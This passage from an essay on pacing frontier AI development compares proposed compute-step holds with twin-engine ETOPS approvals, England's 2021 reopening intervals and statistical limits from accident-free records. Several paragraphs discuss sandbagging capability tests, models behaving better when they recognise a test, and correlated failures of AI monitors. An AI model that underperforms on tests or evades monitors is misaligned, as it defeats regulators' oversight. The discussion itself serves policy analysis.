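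The plan also includes reasons not to wait too long. Arms control agreements end. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties, which lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. Better chips and algorithms might eventually let a university train a dangerous model. During a long hold, the world would also go without AI's help against pandemics and nuclear war. These are arguments for a maximum dwell time of perhaps a decade or two. Neither Larks's plan nor Nardo's growth target includes a maximum.

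It is less clear what decides when the ceiling rises. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see each other's computing but has no decision procedures. The plan's defenders answer that open research would largely fill this gap. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it the main mechanism by which the parties would decide on rules. If a Chinese company tried a risky method, American companies and academics would see it and complain, and the two governments would bargain. Kokotajlo concedes that his greatest worry about the plan is that a regulator will approve something dangerous. Publishing the research gives the regulator better evidence, but it doesn't settle what happens when one government wants the next step and the other does not.

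### Why later holds might be longer

Lifland and colleagues argue that a month of delay is more useful at high capability than at low, which is why the long stop comes near the end. They reason that moving too fast is more dangerous at that stage and that the AIs are better able to help with alignment and government. Kokotajlo thinks that human researchers alone would probably not solve alignment in a decade, but that a billion trustworthy, human-level AIs thinking a hundred times faster than people might do it in a few years.

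This is an argument for unequal dwell times. Suppose a country can accept a total of 12 months of delay across four compute steps, or three months per step if the holds are equal. If the last month at a low compute level is less useful than an extra month at a high one, the country should move that month to the later hold, and keep moving months until there is no more gain. It might end up with holds of one, two, three and six months. The right lengths depend on how quickly new lessons run out at each level, which nobody has measured for AI.

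Saving most of the delay for later assumes that the later hold will happen. Lifland and colleagues recognise that a government planning to wait for a dangerous milestone may change its mind, or may not agree that the milestone has arrived until AI has passed it. The group has run about 100 war games in which participants play governments and companies. Kokotajlo says that the players quite often agree to shut AI down, but usually too late. Role-play is weak evidence about real governments, but it suggests that a plan with short early holds needs the later ones written into law from the start. Early holds also give regulators practice, so the group recommends moderate pacing immediately.

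Holding at a high level is also more dangerous in itself. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026) argued that people would lose control of millions of genius-level agents regardless of regulation and transparency. Plan A relies on guarded data centres and mutual monitoring to prevent this, and its supporters accept that such measures would fail against superintelligence. If they would also fail against somewhat weaker AIs, the long stop belongs at a lower level, where the AIs are less useful but people can still contain them. Weak security is another reason to stop at a lower level, because the models available to steal would be less capable.

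Holds of different lengths require a measure of capability as well as time. Lifland and colleagues suggest an index like Epoch's, with some private tests. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests to avoid the longer hold, but Lifland and colleagues think auditors could catch this by training the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden ability, and by checking the company's research records for signs of deliberate underperformance.

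### Stored chips

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes what is probably the strongest objection to a long hold of this kind in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Plan A reverses the usual problem with a FLOP limit. It slows algorithmic progress and lets computing power grow, because the group behind the plan thinks larger versions of familiar models are safer than new designs. Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to flammable material piled up while people try to contain a fire.

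By his reading of the group's own figures, the world's AI compute grows about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The group estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. If compute has grown by a factor of K, then

speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ K).

A 100-fold increase gives a 25-fold speed-up, and a 10,000-fold increase gives about a 600-fold speed-up. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also know of powerful algorithms that regulators had forbidden, and one that cheated could start using them immediately.

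By the same figures, compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s, so each year of waiting makes a later explosion roughly three times faster. If the agreement collapsed after one year, a takeoff that would have lasted 12 months would last about four. The world would have gained a calm year at the start but lost eight months at the end, which the group considers the valuable ones. The extra year might still be worthwhile if researchers used it well. But a hold that lets chips accumulate needs a credible way to stop people from using them all when it ends.

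Plan A would make the new chips destructible. American companies would build their new data centres in Mongolia and Chinese companies would build theirs in Canada, where the rival country could seize or destroy them without attacking its opponent's homeland. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending a code. Davidson doubts that governments could detect cheating and act within days, and doubts even more that they would choose to. Fear of retaliation discourages countries from launching a nuclear first strike, but here it would discourage China from destroying American data centres after the United States cheated, since China would then lose its own. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the physical economy.

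Kokotajlo replied in the 80,000 Hours interview that the consequences should be huge, because otherwise countries would threaten each other's chips over tariffs. He accepts that a government might back down, but argues that it would do so because it had looked at the published research and judged the danger tolerable, and that the world would still have had several extra years to prepare. This is a fair argument that the agreement would be better than none, but it does not remove the incentive to cheat. A country could reasonably expect its rival to hesitate for a few days, and on Davidson's figures that might be enough.

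Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, which would halt the growth of hardware and let algorithms advance slowly. If this proved too risky, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to remove chips the economy had come to depend on. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative. His main reservation is that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Spare compute would also let developers use a safer method that needed ten times as much of it, such as keeping models' reasoning in words that people can read. Davidson is unsure which plan is safer. Still, his argument is a good reason for a restart by compute steps to limit chip production as well as the size of training runs, especially if some holds will last for years.

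### Covert projects and rival countries

A government might sign an agreement and build AI in secret. The group expects inspectors to trace about 98.5% of existing chips, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. In the comments on Mowshowitz's post, a commenter defending the scenario estimates that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The commenter puts the chance that the project reaches top-expert level undetected before 2040 at about 10%, and the chance that the deal itself dissolves or seriously weakens by then at nearer 50%.

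Kokotajlo adds that anyone who fears a small secret project should fear the present race even more. If a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies, with far more resources, could do it in a few months. This is a good argument for having some agreement, but it is less useful for deciding how long a hold should last, because the secret project keeps working during the hold and a breakthrough in efficiency could make its few chips sufficient.

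If the United States acted alone, its rivals could continue their work openly. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress. They copy published ideas, probably steal some secret ones, and use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Slowing American companies would therefore also slow Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated only about six months for the nearest Chinese company.

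On either estimate, a single country cannot sustain a series of one-year holds in which its companies stop advancing. Lifland and colleagues accept that domestic pacing gains "at most a year or so" unless China also regulates. The United States could speed up again if China came close, and could use the time to protect its models from theft, which might leave it with a larger lead at the dangerous levels. But a hold that ends whenever a rival gets close is no longer a minimum dwell time, and companies would have an incentive to exaggerate how close the rival was.

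The nine-month rule could also leave American developers doing research with weaker models than their Chinese competitors use. If an American developer sells a model in January and may not use it for research until October, a Chinese company can distil it in the meantime and use the copy for research immediately. The copy would be worse than the original, but might well be better than the nine-month-old model the American developer is allowed to use. The developer could limit distillation by restricting access and blocking suspicious customers, but wide public use is one of the things the delay is meant to encourage.

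An international agreement would allow more time, but it would have to satisfy both the United States and China. Davidson calculates that under Plan A the American share of the world's compute would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% by 2040, while China's would rise from 8% to 20%. Published research would also close most of the gap in algorithms, so China would be much stronger if the deal then failed. Kokotajlo calls the loss of the algorithmic lead a serious concession that might persuade China to sign, and says the United States would keep its lead in compute in return. Some critics Mowshowitz discusses expect China to reject any deal that locks in American superiority, and American leaders to insist on one.

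### How far the parties have moved

The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July asked for less than any of these plans, because they wanted only tools for pacing, which prepare for a hold. Lifland and colleagues responded about a week later with measures they think the United States could impose alone, some almost immediately. They are confident that aggressive pacing should begin once companies would rather dismiss all their human programmers than give up AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to begin sooner.

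Kokotajlo also now thinks the scenario should have shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. Among company leaders, Amodei might accept a delay like the nine-month one more readily than Plan A's initial pause, although his own figure is at most a third as long.

The American and Chinese governments are further from accepting a deal. The first criticism on Mowshowitz's list is "America would never do it", and Kokotajlo thinks the United States is less likely than China to want a deal because it is ahead. He suspects that China's leaders do not yet take loss of control very seriously and believe that time favours them. But he notes that the Trump administration changed course abruptly in 2026, from opposing all AI regulation to halting a deployment of Claude over fears that users could get round its safeguards. The group puts the chance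 of something like Plan A at 5% to 20%. Even if governments adopted it, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

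## Twin-engine airliners and the year of service before longer routes

The nine-month delay and Plan A are still proposals, but aviation regulators have been raising a limit in steps since 1985, with minimum periods of service between the steps. The limit is how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from the nearest airport where it could land in an emergency. Regulators measure this distance in minutes of flying time on one engine and call flights beyond the ordinary limit ETOPS, originally short for extended-range operations with two-engine airplanes.

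The ordinary US limit of 60 minutes dated from the era of piston engines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made occasional exceptions, such as 75-minute routes in the Caribbean from 1977. By the mid-1980s a new generation of twin-engine jets had the range to cross oceans and far more reliable engines. Airlines wanted to use them on routes that only three- and four-engine jets were allowed to fly directly, and the FAA had to decide how much experience to require first.

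### A date, a count of hours and a measured rate

The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-42, *Extended Range Operation with Two-Engine Airplanes* (1985), allowed routes up to 120 minutes from an airport on three conditions. The airline needed 12 consecutive months of experience with the same combination of aircraft and engine. Aircraft with that combination normally needed a total of 250,000 engine hours across all airlines (a twin adds two for each hour it flies). Their rate of in-flight engine shutdowns also had to be low and fairly stable, so that the chance of losing both engines to independent causes was at most one in 100 million per hour.

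A second circular, AC 120-42A, raised the ceiling to 180 minutes in December 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) gives the circular's limits on engine shutdowns as about 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180. An airframe-engine combination with a rate between the two could fly 120-minute routes, but the manufacturer had to list the corrections that would bring the rate down to 0.02. An airline then had to fly 120-minute routes for 12 consecutive months before it could move to 180. For a new type of aircraft, reaching 180 minutes took about two years. Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018), a set of slides for airlines, shows the same two periods of roughly 12 months each.

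So the airline had to wait until the requirements for time in service, engine hours and shutdown rate were all met. An example from the FAA shows why neither time nor hours would be enough alone. A fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine hours a year. It would pass 250,000 in about four months, before it had flown through a full year's weather. A fleet of ten would need almost three and a half years, and its record after 12 months would be weak evidence of its reliability, because a single shutdown would raise its rate from zero to 0.014 per 1,000 engine hours.

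Officials could adjust both minimums. The FAA would consider a shorter period for an airline that knew a related engine well from another aircraft. It would consider a longer one if the aircraft had made unusually few takeoffs or had not yet gone through heavy maintenance, since a year of undemanding use could leave the main risks untested. The minimum for engine hours was even more flexible. In July 1995 one version of the Airbus A330 received 180-minute approval after 20,000 engine hours in commercial service, according to Flight International (1995). At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, an average of 0.4 shutdowns would be expected in that time, so even a record with no shutdowns would have been weak evidence, and the approval must have relied heavily on something else.

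The FAA raised the limit for the whole industry much more slowly than a single airline could work up to it. It took three and a half years to go from 120 minutes to 180, and another 11 to allow 207 minutes, on some North Pacific flights only. The 1985 circular set no date for the next rise, and under it the FAA would not consider longer routes until experience clearly justified them. Under Larks's calendar, by contrast, the limit on training rises every January unless all the models fail. The FAA also found that its steps could be too large. AC 120-42A had removed a 138-minute option, and the agency restored it in 1994 because some airlines needed a limit between 120 and 180 minutes.

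### Estimating a disaster from smaller failures

At the FAA's target of one per 100 million flight hours, double engine failures would be too rare to measure by waiting for one. But single shutdowns were common enough to count. In 250,000 engine hours, a fleet would have about 12 at a rate of 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours, and five at 0.02.

If the engines fail independently, the chance of a double failure follows from the rate of single ones. Let r be the shutdown rate per engine hour and d the hours needed to reach an airport. Either engine may fail first, and the other must then fail during the diversion, so

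chance per flight hour ≈ 2 × r² × d.

| Shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours | Diversion time | Double failures per billion flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 120 minutes | 10 |
| 0.05 | 180 minutes | 15 |
| 0.02 | 180 minutes | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 330 minutes | 1.1 |

This simplified calculation gives exactly the 1985 target for a 120-minute route at the 0.05 rate. The same engines would miss the target on a 180-minute route. Engines with a rate of 0.02 would meet it easily, because the calculation squares the shutdown rate but not the diversion time. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-engine Airplanes* (2003) proposed a fuller model that multiplies the length of the route by the average diversion distance and the square of the shutdown rate. It concluded that at a rate of about 0.01, independent engine failures would no longer justify limiting the diversion distance, though other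 dangers, such as fires on board, still would.

The weak point is the assumption that the two engines fail independently. The FAA describes two twin-engine aircraft that landed without engine power after running out of fuel, one in 1983 because the ground crew had loaded too little and one in 2001 because of a leak the pilots had not noticed. Both engines on each aircraft worked properly until the fuel ran out. The 2007 rule added a low-fuel warning to address this, 22 years after the first circular.

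After approval, manufacturers and the FAA kept recalculating the shutdown rate over the latest 12 months, and the FAA could order repairs, shorten the permitted distance or withdraw the approval. It promised not to withdraw an airline's approval for a high rate alone, because one unlucky shutdown can keep a small fleet above the limit for a year.

### The 777's first day

Boeing designed the 777, a large twin, for long routes, and its first customer, United Airlines, wanted to fly them immediately. Under AC 120-42A, United would have spent two years working up to 180-minute approval. During that time, its expensive new aircraft could not have taken the most direct path on some of those routes. Rival aircraft with three or four engines had no such restriction. Boeing therefore asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service.

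The FAA agreed to a new method, called early ETOPS, in which design work and testing replaced the service record. According to the FAA, the manufacturer had to show that the new aircraft did not have the design flaws that had caused trouble on its earlier ones. It also had to test the aircraft and engines rigorously on the ground and in the air, and check the maintenance procedures. A reporting system tracked every significant problem until the manufacturer had fixed it, and had to keep running after the aircraft entered service.

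The figures usually given for the 777 are 1,000 flight cycles on a test aircraft and 3,000 cycles on an engine on the ground. A flight cycle is one takeoff, flight and landing, and an engine cycle runs the engine through the same sequence of power settings. Cycles matter because starting, taking off and cooling down strain an engine more than steady cruising. But even if all 1,000 flights had lasted eight hours, the two engines would have accumulated only 16,000 engine hours, about 6% of the older standard of 250,000. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, Boeing should have expected an average of about 0.3 shutdowns over those flights.

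The tests therefore could not show that the 777 met the required rate, only that particular causes of shutdowns were absent. The FAA inferred from their absence that the rate would be low, which is reasonable if past shutdowns cover most of the ways the new engine might fail.

The FAA granted the approval on 30 May 1995, and United began carrying passengers on 7 June. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), which coordinated European regulators at the time, approved the 777 for only 120 minutes at first and required a year of service before 180. In effect, the JAA gave Boeing credit for only the first of the two years that the FAA had credited. This makes a poor natural experiment, because a few dozen aircraft in their first year would have had too few engine failures to show which authority was right.

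The two sides still disagreed about method in 2007, when the FAA wrote early ETOPS into its regulations. The JAA and the British regulator objected that the test requirements were too rigid, and preferred guidance that officials could settle with each manufacturer. They also wanted a stricter shutdown rate, 0.01, for the 207-minute flights. The FAA rejected both requests. It wanted fixed requirements because nearly all experience with these approvals came from two large manufacturers, and it expected less experienced ones to apply.

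### What testing caught and what it missed

The later engine record supports the FAA's decision. Before 1985 the agency thought the industry could do no better than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, but by 2007 the rate had fallen to 0.01 or lower. At 0.01, a twin on eight-hour flights has one shutdown in about 6,200 flights, as Defense Daily calculates. These figures cover extended-range twins in general, but the 777 cannot have done much worse, because in 2011 versions of it received approval for up to 330 minutes, a level for which the FAA normally requires 0.01 or less. By then airlines had a lot of experience with such routes, including more than 5.5 million flights between 1985 and the 2007 rule, according to Boeing (2015).

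A shared cause can make both engines fail even if each rarely fails on its own. In January 2008 a British Airways 777 lost thrust on both engines as it approached Heathrow and came down short of the runway. Everyone survived. British investigators concluded that ice had probably formed in the fuel system during the long, cold flight from Beijing, then broken loose and restricted fuel flow at the same type of component on each engine. The certification tests had not covered this hazard because nobody had recognised it. The 777 had by then been in service for more than 12 years, so an extra year at 120 minutes would almost certainly not have revealed it.

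Boeing's next new twin, the 787, entered service in October 2011, also with early approval for long routes. During testing in November 2010, an electrical fire forced a 787 to land in Texas, and Boeing stopped test flights for about six weeks and redesigned parts of the power system. The tests did not reveal the fault in the 787's lithium-ion batteries, which no large airliner had used in this way before. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later another battery began to smoke on a domestic flight in Japan. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day, and regulators elsewhere grounded theirs.

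Boeing had estimated that a 787 battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 100,000 hours, at least 200 times the expected rate. Boeing had tested for the right kind of fault, a short circuit inside a cell, and had seen no spread from one cell to the next. The US National Transportation Safety Board later blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a fault, and the FAA for not noticing the omission. All Nippon Airways, which operated the aircraft in the Japanese incident, had replaced ten 787 batteries in 2012 without treating the replacements as a safety matter.

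The older rule's 12-month minimum alone would not have helped, because the 787 had been in service for nearly 15 months. But 100,000 flight hours in a twin is 200,000 engine hours, so if the FAA had insisted on the full 250,000, the 787 would still have been flying shorter routes when the batteries failed. Passengers would have faced the same fires, but never three hours from an airport. This is limited support for counting exposure as well as time, since the FAA often accepted fewer hours and a battery fault might have appeared just as easily at 300,000 hours.

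The 787s returned to service after about three months, although investigators had still not found what started the short circuits. Boeing and the FAA had switched from trying to make the fault extremely rare to making it survivable, by putting the batteries in steel boxes that vented smoke outside.

In 2018 the FAA cut the limit for some 787s with Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140, because certain compressor blades could crack when an engine ran for a long time at high thrust. If one engine stopped, the pilot would have to run the other that way. The first failure could therefore make a second more likely, but the calculation from single shutdowns had assumed that the failures were independent.

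### Whether the exchange would work for an AI model

An AI developer could argue, as Boeing did, that waiting a year before the next step is expensive and that a thorough test programme would find the same problems sooner. This argument held for the 777's engines largely because engineers already knew how jet engines fail. Early ETOPS begins with a list of past faults, and it was weakest on the parts of the 787 that differed most from earlier aircraft. Developers of larger AI models also have a list of known failures, which includes deceiving users, stealing credentials and breaking into outside systems. But a larger model can gain abilities that nobody predicted, and these can bring failures that are not on any list.

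The FAA also had a rate it could measure, and AI developers could use a similar one, such as attempts at unauthorised access per thousand agent hours. Anthropic's review of its past runs suggests that such counts are practical. However, a model may behave better when it recognises a test, which an engine cannot do. The rate would also depend on what people asked the model to do, and some of them would be trying to make it fail.

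Estimating the chance of a disaster from such a rate would be even harder. Suppose a model tries something dangerous in one task in 10,000, and a second model that monitors it misses one attempt in 1,000. If those failures were independent, a dangerous attempt would get through once in 10 million tasks. But if both models learned from similar data, the monitor may be most likely to miss the attempts the first model is most likely to make. Copies of one model share all their faults, so adding more copies as monitors would help little, just as a second engine doesn't help when both engines draw from the same empty fuel tank.

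Third, Boeing had a series of similar earlier aircraft. FAA rules still allow experience with another aircraft to replace part of the 250,000 hours, but a significant portion must come from the candidate aircraft itself. A new, larger AI model has no service record of its own, and one of the main purposes of the hold is to find out whether its failures would resemble its predecessor's.

An ETOPS step also differs from a compute step because the aircraft stays the same. An airline that moved from 120 to 180 minutes flew the same aircraft a little further from land, so its year of service was direct evidence about the next step. A compute step produces a new model, which is more like replacing the aircraft. The closer parallel is a rule that widens the permitted uses of one finished model, like the nine-month wait before it may help with AI research. This parallel is also imperfect, because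 the model does no AI research during the wait, while an airline at 120 minutes is already doing almost everything it will do at 180.

For a larger model, testing could reasonably replace waiting only when developers already know of a fault and can provoke it reliably, such as a particular way of getting round the model's safeguards. If a developer had found that weakness in the last model, fixed its cause and attacked the new model thousands of times without success, another six months of ordinary use would probably reveal little more about it. The remaining time would be for finding faults like the one in the 787's battery, and regulators could not treat any part of a model trained from scratch at a larger size as already proven in service.

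## England's 2021 reopening and its five-week minimum

In early 2021 the British government worked out a minimum interval between the steps of England's reopening from the delays in its own data, whereas the 12 months that an airline had to spend at each level before flying further from land is a round number. England was in its third COVID-19 lockdown, and the UK Government's *COVID-19 Response − Spring 2021* (2021) set out a roadmap for lifting it in four steps, at least five weeks apart. The effect of each step would take about four weeks to show in the data, and the government then wanted to give people and businesses a week's notice of the next one.

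### Where the five weeks came from

When a government lifts a restriction, people meet more and the virus spreads faster, but officials see this only after a series of delays. Ward and Johnsen (2021), in *Understanding an evolving pandemic*, estimated these delays from UK patient records, assuming from earlier research that symptoms typically begin about five days after infection. People who needed hospital treatment were admitted 8.0 to 9.7 days after infection on average, depending on the phase of the pandemic, and those who died did so after 17.4 to 24.7 days. Hospitals and laboratories then had to report the cases before they appeared in the government's daily figures.

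These are the delays for one patient. A change in the rate of spread takes longer to detect, because the extra infections have to accumulate. In March 2021 Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told MPs that reopening schools might raise R, the average number of people each infected person infects, by anything from 10% to 50% (Science and Technology Committee, *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks*, 2021). Suppose each round of infection takes five days. After three rounds, a 50% rise in R would make new infections about 3.4 times what they would have been, which would be easy to see. A 10% rise would make them only a third higher. The patients from that third round would reach hospital about nine days later, or 24 days after the schools opened.

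SAGE, the group of scientists that advises the government in emergencies, arrived at a similar figure. According to *SAGE 81 minutes* (2021), estimates of R lagged behind changes in transmission by two to three weeks, and it would take around four weeks to be confident about the effect of a step. If the government needed another week between deciding and acting, the gap between steps should be at least five weeks.

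The four weeks also had to cover the analysis. *Comparison of the 2021 COVID-19 roadmap projections against public health data* (Keeling, Dyson and colleagues, 2022) describes the routine behind each decision. Modellers used data up to Monday or Tuesday evening and presented their results to an expert committee on Wednesday and to SAGE on Thursday. Ministers announced their decision the following Monday, and it took effect a week later. A decision announced exactly four weeks after a step was therefore based on only about three weeks of data.

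A regulator could use the same sum for other hazards:

minimum interval = time for harm to appear + time to report it + time to analyse it + notice.

In England the first two terms together came to about three weeks and the other two to a week each. The total depends on which sign of harm officials choose to watch. Waiting for data on deaths as well as hospital admissions before each decision would have added 9 to 15 days.

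An interval based on average delays is long enough to detect a common harm, because plenty of cases will appear early, but it is too short for a rare one. People who fell ill in autumn 2020 and later died did so an average of 23 days after infection, but the curve that Ward and Johnsen fitted to the data implies that one in 20 of them died after more than 45 days. If officials expect only a handful of cases, they have to make the interval long enough to include the slow ones.

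### Dates that could only move later

| Step | What reopened | Earliest date | Actual date | Weeks since the previous change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first part | Schools | 8 March | 8 March | – |
| 1, second part | Small outdoor gatherings, outdoor sport | 29 March | 29 March | 3 |
| 2 | Shops, hairdressers, gyms, outdoor service in pubs | 12 April | 12 April | 2 |
| 3 | Indoor service in pubs, hotels, cinemas | 17 May | 17 May | 5 |
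| 4 | Nightclubs; end of legal limits on social contact | 21 June | 19 July | 9 |

Each later step had a "no earlier than" date. Bad results could delay a step past that date, but it could not happen sooner even if results were good. If one step was late, the later ones had to move back too, so that each still had its five weeks. Under a fixed calendar, a late step would leave less time for observation before the next one.

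Before each step, the government reviewed the data against four tests. The vaccination programme had to be going well, and there had to be evidence that vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths. The government also had to be satisfied that infection rates did not risk a surge in admissions that the health service could not sustain, and that new variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed its assessment of the risks.

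None of these tests included a number. At the March hearing the MP Graham Stringer asked what level of infections or admissions would count as failure, and Vallance replied that the scientists had not recommended precise figures because ministers should decide how much risk to accept. Stringer concluded that "data, not dates" was just a slogan. He had a point, since nobody outside government could check whether a step had passed the tests. But a threshold set in February could easily have been wrong by June, because vaccination was changing how many infections led to hospital admission.

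The changes of 29 March came only two weeks before Step 2, and one week before ministers had to decide on it. The government avoided breaking its five-week rule by counting these changes as part of Step 1. The minutes of the *Eighty-fifth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 31 March 2021* (2021) warn that the effect of the changes would be hard to determine until nearly the end of April. A regulator of AI training could make the same mistake by allowing new uses of current models while keeping the compute limit unchanged, which would leave too little time to observe those uses before the next step.

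### Pressure to go faster

By the second week of March, the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital had fallen below 10,000, from a peak of more than 39,000 in January. The Covid Recovery Group, which had more than 70 MPs, was pressing the prime minister to relax more of the rules sooner, according to the BBC's *Covid-19*. Businesses had strong reasons to want the same. The UK Government reported that 62% of hotel, pub and restaurant businesses had paused trading in late January and early February. Two hospitality businessmen, Sacha Lord and Hugh Osmond, lost a High Court case seeking to have indoor service resume in April, at the same time as shops.

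Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, answered that the government needed at least about four weeks to tell whether a step had gone slightly worse than expected, PoliticsHome reported. He also warned that lifting restrictions quickly would cause a wave of infections among younger adults, who had not yet been vaccinated, according to the Morning Advertiser's *'Highly doubtful' lockdown will end earlier than roadmap dates* (2021). He told MPs that many leaders during the pandemic had wished they had been more careful in lifting restrictions, in evidence quoted by The Herald.

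The government kept to its dates, although the interval was only a policy that ministers could have changed. Publishing the reason for the five weeks probably helped. Anyone who wanted a three-week gap had to explain how ministers would know what effect the last step had had. They could not tell from falling case numbers, which mostly reflected the period before the step.

### Delta and the last step

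The Delta variant emerged in England around mid-April, about the time of Step 2. The projections for Step 3, which went ahead on 17 May, did not include it. Hospital admissions began to climb during May and early June, although the central projection had them staying roughly level. Keeling and colleagues later estimated that Delta was 67% more transmissible than Alpha, the variant it replaced.

Ministers had to decide on Step 4 by the second week of June, but the modellers still did not know how well the vaccines worked against Delta. Their central assumption was that one dose cut the risk of hospital admission by 64% and two doses by about 90%, but the figure for one dose could have been from about 58% to 85%. They could not reliably measure the effect of Step 3 either, because Delta was spreading at the same time and they had only three weeks of data, when the minimum for measuring even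 one change had been five.

On 14 June, Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced that Step 4 would be delayed until 19 July so that more people could have a second dose. Under the central assumption, a second dose would reduce a person's risk of hospital admission from 36% of an unvaccinated person's to about 10%. By 19 July, 68.2% of adults in England had received two doses and 87.5% at least one, according to *Non-pharmaceutical interventions, vaccination, and the SARS-CoV-2 delta variant in England*.

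The extra weeks were therefore mainly for protecting people, and only partly for learning. In February, SAGE had expected this kind of benefit to run out once every adult had been offered a first dose, after which further delay would change the timing of the next wave but not its size by much. Delta made the second dose more important, which gave the government a reason to wait longer. An AI hold could work the same way if developers and their customers used the time to fix security weaknesses, and there would be less reason to extend it once they had finished.

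The effect of the four-week delay is harder to judge. *Statistical and agent-based modelling of the transmissibility of different SARS-CoV-2 variants* describes projections from June 2021 in which opening on 21 June led to a large third wave of admissions and deaths, and a one-month delay substantially reduced the wave but did not prevent it. But when Keeling and colleagues compared their own June projections with later data, they found that the central ones had overestimated admissions. The vaccines had worked about as well as the optimistic assumption, and people had become more cautious when they heard about Delta. Opening on time might therefore have done less damage than ministers feared, although this cannot be tested.

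The delay did not provide a stable period for observation. The European football championship brought people together in late June and early July. Later in July, the contact-tracing app sent isolation alerts to so many people that infections fell sharply. Admissions then stayed high and roughly level for about four months, whereas the June models had projected a single wave.

Keeling and colleagues also found that people changed their behaviour more slowly when the government lifted restrictions than when it imposed them. If so, four weeks of data may have missed part of each step's effect. Companies that adopt a new AI model may also take months to trust it with important work, so data from the first weeks after a release could understate the model's effects.

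### A numerical test that states could ignore

The United States had tried more precise criteria a year earlier. On 16 April 2020, the federal government advised states to wait for a 14-day decline in reported symptoms, and in either cases or the share of tests that were positive, before starting to reopen. States were to meet the criteria again before each later phase, but governors did not have to follow the guidelines. Georgia let gyms and hair salons reopen on 24 April, eight days after the guidelines appeared, and several other states also began reopening without the full decline.

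Even a state that followed the guidelines could have moved too soon. If estimates of transmission lag by two to three weeks, as SAGE found, then a 14-day decline that starts on the day of reopening mostly reflects how people behaved before reopening. England's tests were vaguer, but its interval was long enough for a step's effect to begin to show. The government that set the interval also controlled the restrictions, and a threshold for AI training would likewise need someone with the power to refuse the next step.

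### Using the formula for AI

Suppose a harm from a new AI model typically appears after three months of use, takes two months to reach the authorities and takes one month to analyse, and developers need a month's notice of the next step. The minimum interval between steps is then seven months. If the law made developers report within a week, the interval would fall to a little over five months, so a company that wants shorter holds can get them by reporting faster. SAGE looked for similar ways to save time, through wastewater tests and behaviour surveys that might reveal a change before patients reached hospital.

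The numbers for AI would be much less certain. England counted infections daily and also ran a household survey, which estimated that 481,300 people had the virus in one week of February 2021, give or take about 30,000. No comparable count exists for AI incidents, and some of those in 2026 took months to come to light. Doctors also already knew what harm to look for and had thousands of records to measure the delays from. A regulator can estimate how long a known AI failure takes to appear, but can only guess the first term of the formula for a failure that nobody has seen.

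Reversing a bad step would also be harder with AI compute. England could close its pubs again, although infections would keep rising for a while. A government could lower a compute limit, but it could not recover a dangerous model that someone had already copied.

How much changes during a delay also matters more than how long the delay lasts. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* put the delay between infection and detection in early 2020 at about three doubling times, so by the time officials detected a given number of infections, there were about eight times as many. If raw FLOP were held constant for seven months, algorithmic progress at 3x a year would nearly double effective compute.

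## Self-driving cars and what a period without accidents proves

England's officials could set a five-week interval because they knew which harm to look for and saw many cases of it every day. A regulator that holds AI training at one level may see no serious harm during the whole period, and must then decide how much that proves. Engineers have argued over the same problem in self-driving cars for a decade, because developers want to cite a long record without deaths as proof of safety.

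### The rule of three

Suppose a system goes through n independent trials, such as miles or conversations, and each has the same small chance p of a harmful event. The chance that nothing happens in any of them is (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate at which the clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate they cannot rule out therefore satisfies

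(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that 95% confidence in this limit means that if the true rate were above it, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the limit, a claim that would also require stating how likely the various rates seemed before the trials.

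By the same rule, a system with no events in n trials could still have an average of three in the next n, at the highest rate not ruled out. If ten times as many people use the system in the next period, that average could rise to 30.

### 275 million miles

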